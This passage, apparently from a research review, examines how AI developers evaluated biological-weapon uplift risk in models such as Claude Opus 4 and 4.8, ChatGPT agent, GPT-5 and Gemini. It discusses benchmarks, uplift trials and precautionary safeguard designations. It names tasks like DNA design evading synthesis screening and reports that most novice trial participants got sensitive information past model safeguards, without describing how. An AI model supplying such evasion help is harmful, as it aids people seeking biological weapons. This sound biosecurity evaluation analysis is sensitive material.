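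The long virology tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 test whether an AI agent, a model that works through a job with software tools, can carry out a plan from start to finish. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. A model can answer isolated questions well and still fail at a task with many steps, so these tests come closer to measuring the help an attacker would need. But carrying out a long plan is also a general skill, and a model that acquires it will be better at software engineering too.

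*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks that range from benign to dual-use (useful for both good and harm). The agents had to design DNA fragments that a laboratory can join together, write code for a laboratory robot, and design DNA that evades synthesis screening. Their refusals offer a rough independent check on the scale above. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at screening evasion, although the researchers had worded the task to hide its purpose. Only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts at the robot task.

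Excluding refusals, every model beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The models did worst on screening evasion, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a published method. They did well when they could apply documented techniques, but less well when they had to invent one. So even on tasks close to weapons work, a low score may reflect weak creative reasoning, which a better general model would not have.

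### Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8, published on May 28, 2026, used five automated biological tests, three for its lower threshold and two for its upper one. Anthropic held no red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants because it judged that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable system at the time. The table gives the main results and the level above which Anthropic calls a capability notable.

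| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Notable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.221 (average expert) |
| Long virology task 1, end to end | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2, end to end | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 | 75th percentile of human participants |
| RNA prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 | none set |
| Viral-shell prediction, reasoning only | 0.798 | 0.837 | score of a specialised protein model |

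Both models scored more than twice the expert average on the VCT. The test can still rank them, but neither score can support a claim that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. On the long tasks, Opus 4.8 fell just short of the mark once and passed it once.

Anthropic gave the least weight to screening evasion, the most weapons-specific of the five tests, and does not rely on it when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Opus 4.8 did better on this test than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic believes the automated grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

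For the upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic used the two most general of the five tests, both from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In the RNA test, a model receives a small set of measurements and almost no information about where the sequences come from. It must predict how well other sequences function and then design better ones. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the upper end of the American job market for machine learning in biology. In the other test, a model predicts whether a virus widely used in gene therapy can still package genetic material after changes to its shell.

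Anthropic calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". A model that cannot predict how a sequence will behave is unlikely to design a new weapon, but making such predictions is also part of a gene-therapy scientist's job. Passing some sequence tests may not even show that a model has this skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of capabilities and safeguards, warns that models can solve some of them using simple statistical features such as sequence length.

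The RNA results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Opus 4.8 predicted the function of the full set of sequences better than Mythos Preview and 90% of the human participants did. Anthropic then added an analysis of the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 did no better than chance. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that a laboratory would develop only the best candidates. Still, it introduced the analysis to explain why a higher score did not mean more risk, and an outsider would have more confidence in a measure chosen beforehand.

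Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos Preview, citing nine general life-science results as part of its evidence. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven, the same on one and better on one. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on even more general evidence. It ran no dedicated red-teaming and instead used the biological tests and an organic chemistry test, on which the two models scored 86.2% and 86.5%.

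It is reasonable for Anthropic to use general tests to compare a new model with Mythos Preview. If making a weapon requires good science, a model that is worse at science is unlikely to be more dangerous, even if good science alone is not enough to make a weapon. But this argument works only while the new model is weaker than Mythos Preview at ordinary biology. Once a model is stronger, Anthropic has to go back to slower tests with human experts.

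Mythos Preview stayed below the upper threshold because of its limitations in "open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment, and hypothesis triage". These are all weaknesses in general science, and researchers who want a model to help them cure diseases would want them fixed.

One result suggests that the VCT measures more than general troubleshooting. Opus 4.8 scored 59.6% at fixing errors in molecular biology protocols, up from 51.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but its VCT score fell from 0.50 to 0.47. The drop is small, and it might reflect refusals, because Anthropic tests models with their safeguards in place unless it states otherwise.

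### Do general and hazardous scores rise together?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most (the first principal component). This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's general score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by general score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means identical rankings and −100% means opposite ones.

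Scores on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark named after weapons of mass destruction, had a correlation of −87.5% with models' general capability scores. The sign is negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP scores, so that a higher number meant less hazardous knowledge. More capable models knew more hazardous biology. The correlation with the computing power used in training was stronger still, at −91.1%. WMDP's biology questions followed general capability more closely than GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, which had a correlation of 77.7%.

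These figures are two years old, and the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Across a range that wide, almost any test of knowledge will correlate with general capability. WMDP is also mostly a test of recall, so the correlation may well be lower for the VCT or the long virology tasks.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion for a different skill. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares how often 32 models generate valid biological sequences with how often their output qualifies as hazardous. The rank correlation was 0.82, both before and after controlling for how often each model refused. Part of this correlation probably follows from the design, since both numbers come from the same series of filters and a sequence presumably has to be valid before it can qualify as hazardous.

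Hazardous knowledge seems to rise with general capability by default, but a developer can deliberately separate the two, at least on the WMDP benchmark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an "unlearning" method that lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general capabilities.

### Why a passed test cannot rule risk out

To support the claim that a model cannot help a novice, a test must be clearly easier than helping a novice, and the model must clearly fail it.

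OpenAI's assessment of o1-preview in September 2024 is an early example of this problem. The company said the model could not meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. It released the model before completing a laboratory study it was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its evidence on laboratory skill came from three multiple-choice tests, and critics soon pointed out that none of them clearly met both conditions.

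ProtocolQA was easy enough that failing it would have suggested limited ability, but the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, compared with about 79% for human experts with a search engine. On a test of tacit knowledge by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, a nearly finished version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether this was a pass. The model fell short on Cloning Scenarios, a LAB-Bench test about multi-step DNA experiments, where it scored 39%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for random guessing. But that test is hard even for specialists, who typically need dedicated software and between ten minutes and an hour per question, so a model could fail it and still coach a beginner through simpler work.

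The critics had not shown that o1-preview was dangerous, only that OpenAI's evidence could not establish that it was safe.

Saturation can make a test useless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 95% of models that could help a novice towards a weapon pass a test, but only 10% of harmless models do. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10), and a failure divides them by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). If general progress then raises the pass rate among harmless models to 95%, neither result changes the odds, even though the test questions are the same.

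Ho and Berg found that models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but clearly exceeded them on nearly all of these tests by June 2025. In July 2025, after testing 18 models from seven developers, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of them belonged in its warning zone for biological and chemical risk. It added that any firmer claim would need more detailed study of the threats.

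### The physical stages

The tests also cover some stages of weapons work more than others. Anterola and colleagues divide the route to a biological attack into six stages and observe that the VCT, ProtocolQA and long written questions mostly cover planning and the parts of the technical work that depend on information. They find no agreed tests of AI for turning an agent into a usable weapon or delivering it, the stages they consider to have the highest potential consequence. OpenAI has written questions on every stage of its own five-stage scheme, from idea to release, but for physical steps these test only whether a model can describe the step correctly, which is much easier than performing it.

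Ho and Berg identify two obstacles that the companies' tests barely cover: manual skill that people learn only by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists do not seem to rank it above other obstacles. Some people already have access to a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions instead of assessments that lack a sound theoretical basis.

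In a laboratory trial by Liu and colleagues, an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code for a robot that joins DNA fragments using a commercial kit. A human assistant supplied photographs of the equipment and passed on error messages, but did not correct the code. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is routine molecular biology, so the trial again measured general skill, but it shows that software can take over some of the work that would otherwise require an experienced person. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks did not test other steps towards harm.

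The tests best cover reading, explaining and planning, the stages at which language models are strongest. This clustering probably makes general competence look more decisive than it is. Whether high scores are a fair warning depends on how hard the untested stages are.

### The case for the tests

The people who build these tests have a good answer to part of this objection. Biosecurity experts selected the pathogens for the HPCT, and the long virology tasks follow the steps an attacker would have to take, so the questions were not chosen merely for their difficulty. If specialists who study attacks conclude that troubleshooting is one of the main obstacles, then developers should test it, even if it is also useful for vaccines. On this view, the tests overlap with ordinary biology because weapons work requires some of the same skills, not because the tests are flawed.

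SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* also accepts that studies of what people achieve with AI in real laboratories would be stronger evidence than tests of models, but it argues that tests occupy "a specific and important position" below them. Tests are cheap enough to run on every new model, unlike laboratory studies.

Expert selection makes it more likely that a model that fails the tests is safe, but it does much less to distinguish a model that could really help an attacker from one that is simply good at virology. Developers need that distinction once their models pass, though they have less reason to pursue it than they used to. Anthropic already applies its lower-threshold protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so it has put its effort into better tests for the upper threshold instead of upgrading those for the lower one.

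## What evidence lay behind the precautionary designations of 2025?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the safeguards for their lower thresholds to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Neither company claimed to have shown that any of these models had crossed the threshold. In August, Google reported a possible warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and in November it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's threshold.

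Developers may have made these decisions because their models had become good enough at science in general, in which case any model of the same quality would have received the same treatment. Another possibility is that they acted on trials and expert reviews of weapons work, and general progress only explains why those results arrived in 2025. Asking what each developer would have done with a model that had the same general skill but no weapons-specific result helps to decide between these explanations.

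### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, and applied ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. It could not rule out the need, because the model had shown "clearly superior performance" on key tests compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous release.

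Outperforming its predecessor is not by itself evidence that Opus 4 could help someone make weapons, so it matters which tests it did better on. The table gives the main results from the system card, the safety report Anthropic released with the two new models.

| Test | Kind of evidence | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Bounds Anthropic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to acquire a weapon | Weapons-specific | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× |
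| Long virology task 1 | Nearer weapons | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Rules out below 0.50, rules in above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | Nearer weapons | slightly below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same |
| Questions about biological weapons, answered better than experts | Weapons-specific | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Middle | above experts | above experts | above experts | 22.1% (average expert) |
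| Four LAB-Bench tasks | General biology | below Sonnet 4 on three | near human level on three | human level on three | Human level on all four |

The planning trial is the most direct evidence in the table because it measured what people achieved with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%.

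uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The figure for Opus 4 is about 2.5, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had said would keep risk at acceptable levels. But Anthropic concluded that this was "sufficiently close" to the bound that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The trial was small enough to justify this apparent departure from the company's own bound. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around the control average. If that is the standard deviation between participants, the average of nine people has a standard error of about four points, so a shift of 2.5 points could easily be chance. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the control group would have had to average 15%, which is much less likely.

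The trial could hardly have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the model's users would have given a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic also gave an alternative bound, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, the largest possible result was 0.75. Anthropic describes human uplift trials as typical of the tests that can establish that a model *has* crossed a threshold, but this one could only show that a model had not crossed it or leave the question open.

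The trial was also text-based, and Anthropic calls such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical skill. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, had at least one critical failure.

The expert red-teaming also gave mixed results. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models for three days, then judged whether releasing each one without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have prevented many actors from succeeding. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before, though Anthropic did not publish what the difference was.

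The weapons-specific evidence was mixed. Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons are the purest test of weapons knowledge in the table, and Opus 4 did slightly worse on them than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. No model could design DNA that both assembled correctly and evaded synthesis screening. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg asked whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision, and quoted the company's explanation that "continued improvements in CBRN-related knowledge and capabilities" had made it impossible to clearly rule out the risk. The tests show improvement in capabilities much more clearly than in knowledge.

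General skill probably produced part of the improvement on the weapons tasks too. Anthropic attributes the gains on the long virology tasks mainly to sequence design, which is also everyday work in molecular biology. In the planning trial, participants could use Claude's research tools, and a model that is good at finding and combining papers should help with almost any plan. The trial did not include a group planning a harmless project of similar difficulty, which could have separated general skill from weapons-specific skill. If the model had also raised that group's scores two and a half times, general skill would explain the whole result.

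Sonnet 4 offers a rougher comparison. It beat Sonnet 3.7 on three of the four LAB-Bench tasks, so its general biology had improved, but Anthropic still released it without ASL-3. Better general biology was therefore not sufficient for the designation. Sonnet 4's scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle zone where Anthropic requires further evaluation, and the results of the red-teaming and the planning trial then supported release without ASL-3. However, the trial tested an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Opus 4 was also stronger than Sonnet 4 in both general biology and the weapons tasks, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered.

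Evidence about weapons explains Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4 fairly well, but it does not explain why the safeguards were ready. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply them to its next frontier model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were required and to start improving them early. Before launching Opus 4, it had already paid outside researchers to attack the new filters on Sonnet 3.7.

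A model with Opus 4's general skill but low scores on every weapons task would probably have launched with the same safeguards, at least for a while. But Anthropic would not have had the same reason to keep them. When it announced its decision, the company reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

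In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on June 18, 2025, OpenAI predicted that its upcoming models would reach High. Its stated reason was that the general capabilities that drive scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. OpenAI said that o3, its best-known reasoning model at the time, remained below High, although it had already given o3 early versions of the new safeguards.

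Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI based the decision on "an incremental improvement" over earlier models that were "already on the cusp" of High. It argued that recent steps might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold.

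This argument is reasonable because small gains can add up, which is also why a moving baseline can hide a rise in capability. Anthropic had the same worry about one of its own tests, and warned in the Opus 4 system card of gradual changes that "mask the crossing of important thresholds". But the argument applies to any kind of improvement. If o3 was already at the edge of the threshold, a small gain in general research skill would be enough to cross it.

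OpenAI's own written tests showed little gain of any kind:

- On SecureBio's virology questions, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human.
- On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, it had the highest score of any model but remained below the median of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%.
- On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge at the five stages of making a biological threat, every model beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts, at 63%, and none matched the experts' combined answers, at 80%.
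- On long questions about the same five stages, ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% at every stage.

Only the last two of these tests follow the route to a weapon, and OpenAI reported no clear advance over o3 on either.

SecureBio's outside assessment found that ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that depended on retrieving and analysing many sources, and performed at roughly the same level on other tasks. The improvement was clearest on World-Class Biology, a set of extremely hard questions that SecureBio uses as a harmless proxy for weapons-related work. On ten questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any new model in the comparison. On fifteen hard questions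 from the Virology Capabilities Test, ChatGPT agent failed, as o3 had.

The model's main advance was therefore in literature research, one of the most general scientific skills. In SecureBio's review, two virologists spent about ten hours with the model and found that it gave better access to obscure publications and could cover background, experimental design and practical advice in one exchange. SecureBio also judged the model more accurate than o3 at identifying practical ways to cause harm, and wrote that its research ability provided some qualitatively new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious actor. These findings are specific to weapons, even if the model's general research skill explains them.

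Another seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these users already have laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still lack practical skills, and the model's mistakes could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. However, the experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

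This fits the designation poorly, because High concerns help to people with basic training, and the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more training. OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem. Its threat model for ChatGPT agent included a second scenario, in which the model helps *experts* to create, modify and deploy known biological threats. This scenario falls between High and Critical, and OpenAI says it put safeguards in place for it before launch, although no threshold required them.

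OpenAI did not report a trial comparing novices working with and without the model when it assessed ChatGPT agent's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, listed one only for Anthropic. Without such a trial, OpenAI had to use test scores and expert opinion to infer how much the model would help novices.

OpenAI's decision fits the general-competence reading better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI had forecast the decision from general progress, explained it by an incremental improvement, and found that improvement mostly in the model's ability to search and combine sources. SecureBio's red-teaming gives the weapons-evidence reading some support, but OpenAI did not cite it as the reason. OpenAI would probably have given the same designation to a model that was equally good at research, even without the red-teaming.

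Outside reactions focused on the precaution. According to Fortune (2025), Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had activated safeguards despite lacking definitive evidence. A colleague said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive mitigations. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, praised the classification as an example for other developers because OpenAI had not waited for definitive evidence of risk.

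### GPT-5

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released on August 7. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it treated the reasoning version of the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable, but wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability. Read literally, this means that GPT-5 had not reached High.

OpenAI's card includes SecureBio's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had placed below High seven weeks earlier. The table shows selected results. For the last two rows, SecureBio used versions without safeguards.

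| Test | Kind of evidence | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | General biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Middle | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Nearer weapons | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Long virology design task | Nearer weapons | 0.825 | 0.830 | not given |
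| DNA design with screening evasion | Weapons-specific | 0.579 | 0.493 | not given |

GPT-5 and o3 are nearly equal in both general biology and weapons-related work, and GPT-5 is a little worse on the test about dangerous pathogens. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's newest test, GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point. For this test, scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves, altered them so that no copy existed online, and described realistic mistakes for the model to find.

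The exception is screening evasion, where GPT-5 scored 0.086 higher, well beyond the reported margins of about 0.03. This is the most weapons-specific result in the table, so someone who favours the weapons-evidence reading could cite it. But OpenAI did not mention it when explaining the designation, and SecureBio described the two models as broadly similar after its own red-teaming.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High with almost no new weapons-specific evidence, so it would almost certainly have treated a similar model the same way with none. GPT-5's measured competence in biology had also barely risen, which is a problem for the simple form of the general-competence reading. If current capability had decided the classification, o3 and GPT-5 should have received the same one. The differences were OpenAI's forecast of what the next updates would do and the precedent it had set with ChatGPT agent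 three weeks earlier.

GPT-5 may have been better in a way that biology tests do not capture. OpenAI reports that, in ordinary conversations, the share of claims that were factually wrong was 65% lower for the reasoning version than for o3. The experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent had named incorrect details as one of the main obstacles for a user, so a more reliable model could help a novice more even if its best answers were no better. That would be a clear case of general progress raising biological risk. But OpenAI did not make this argument, and nobody appears to have tested it on biological tasks for GPT-5.

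### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's procedure has an intermediate step that the other two companies' procedures lack. Under its Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, the company runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag models that may be approaching a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. It also intends to evaluate any model that could be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. An alert is a reason to examine a model more closely, and a model can trigger one without having reached the critical capability level.

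This seems to be what happened with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated August 1, 2025, contains the assessment. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, "exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a full safety review, which found that Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1. The Decoder described this as crossing a critical threshold in some risk areas, which is a stronger claim than reaching an alert threshold.

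Deep Think was best known for mathematics. Google said that the public version reached bronze-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google thus reviewed the model because of its general competence, and based its findings on tests in the CBRN domain. The public account does not establish whether Deep Think did better on tasks chosen for their relevance to weapons or on biology in general.

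Three months later, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, its newer flagship, had not reached the level, as Anterola and colleagues record. This is the best counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently capable model ended up above the lower threshold in 2025. The model's safeguards should not have helped it stay below the level, because Google's report on the model defines critical capability levels as those that may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures".

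But the definition had changed between the two assessments. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures. It also described a broader assessment in which it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable, instead of relying on early warning tests alone. A stronger model could get a milder verdict because the tests had improved, the definition had narrowed, or the warning about Deep Think had been a false alarm.

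The two Gemini verdicts are consistent, since one concerned an alert and the other the threshold itself. They give limited support to the weapons-evidence reading, because Google DeepMind evidently did not treat general strength as enough. They also show that a developer could release a leading model in late 2025 without declaring the lower threshold crossed, even as a precaution.

### The reply that ruling out was the rule

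On the day Opus 4 came out, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered the obvious complaint that the companies had restricted their models without showing that they were dangerous. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published by TIME, quotes him as saying that the company was not "claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He said it was close enough "that we can't rule it out", and that in that situation Anthropic wanted to lean towards caution.

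Kaplan made two stronger claims in the same interview. He said Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the uplift trials than both Google search and earlier models, which matches the published figures. He also said Anthropic's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". That claim depends on a model of how trial results translate into real attempts, and Anthropic says in the system card that it is not sure how they do.

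Kaplan's main reply is good. Well before Opus 4 existed, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else apply the higher standard. An uplift of 2.53 is not sufficiently far below a bound of 2.8 on any natural reading. The objection that Anthropic had not proved the danger is therefore an objection to the rule rather than to how the company applied it.

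Anthropic's announcement leaves it slightly unclear whether ASL-3 was optional. It presents the standard as a choice the policy allowed, since a developer may deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. But the policy required ASL-3 if Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Both reasons seem to have applied, because Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards before the test results made them obligatory.

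Kaplan's reply also means that the designation of a model with "no weapons-specific result" depends on why it has none. If a strong general model does badly on weapons tasks, the developer can rule out the threshold, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4. If the developer never runs such tests, or every recent model passes them, the developer can't rule it out, so the model receives the safeguards by default, under the same designation as a model with alarming results.

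The two readings are closer than they first appear. By the time of Opus 4, all of Anthropic's recent models had passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the company considered the test saturated. General progress had made the test useless as reassurance, so the case for safety depended on the weapons-related results from the planning trial, the red-teaming and the long virology tasks, which were not strong enough to support it.

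The reply works less well for OpenAI. Its explanation for ChatGPT agent is similar to Kaplan's, since it is hard to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold when it improves on others that were already close. But for GPT-5, OpenAI gave readiness as its primary reason. A company can sensibly run its safeguards early to learn how they work, as Anthropic did. But the label "High" then reflects a decision about preparation, and outsiders who take it as a measurement of the model will be misled.

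### What became of the designations

Anthropic and OpenAI both presented their decisions as provisional, and the first documents that followed neither confirmed nor overturned them.

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company kept ASL-3 for the new version "as a precautionary measure" and refers readers to the original decision. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no new uplift trial or expert red-teaming. Its policy did not require more, because a full assessment is required only when a model is notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements in training and technique have accumulated.

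Opus 4.1's automated results were almost the same as Opus 4's. It scored 0.86 on the first long virology task, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4, and 0.67 on the second, compared with 0.72. These scores justify treating the two versions alike, but they could not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.1 therefore received the same precautionary designation while that question was still open.

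In the GPT-5 card, its next statement after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI repeated that it lacked definitive evidence. It also had much less reason to look for any, because it was treating GPT-5 as High in preparation for later models and had little to gain from proving that GPT-5 itself fell short.

Anthropic had a similar incentive. Each new model was at least as capable as the one before, so a laborious study showing that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 would have been out of date by the time it finished. Once the company protected new models at the public frontier by default, the answer for Opus 4 no longer affected any decision.

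## Does a model's general ability in biology give a novice real help towards a weapon?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI designated three models without showing that any of them could help a novice make a weapon. Whether general scientific progress *should* carry a model over the lower threshold depends on whether being good at ordinary biology is enough for a model to give a novice real help towards a weapon. If it is, a threshold that general progress crosses is working correctly. If the novice gains little, the threshold makes developers put safeguards on good science models because of a skill that does not lead to the harm.

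The most direct evidence comes from human uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Trials in a real laboratory have to use harmless tasks, so any help the model gives there comes from general competence. These trials therefore test whether a model's general ability in biology helps a novice, but they leave out any step that only a weapon-maker needs.

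### Tasks on paper and on a computer

The early trials found little evidence that models gave real help. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. All participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage from the idea for an attack to the release of an agent.

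GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so their larger gain may partly reflect fewer refusals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a similar exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

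Newer models help much more with this kind of work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet also had scores for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat them on three. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

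Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 supports the same conclusion, having found a 2.5-fold improvement in written plans. A model's general ability in biology now gives novices substantial help with any task whose product is an answer or a document.

### Tasks in a laboratory

Trials in which novices do the physical work are rare and mostly tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a job of about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the o1 group and one in the internet-only group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the o1 group and three in the internet-only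 group.

If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable about one time in four, and a final result at least as favourable as the one observed about one time in two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would hide part of any difference o1 made. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and acknowledge that it was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Their observations are more useful than the totals. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Users of o1 did not have this problem, but some complained that its long answers slowed them down.

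The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

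After four hours of training in how to use language models, 77 participants kept access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 from August, so the group with model access had at least two of the three models that developers had designated as a precaution.

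Three of the five tasks formed a core series representing how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
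| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
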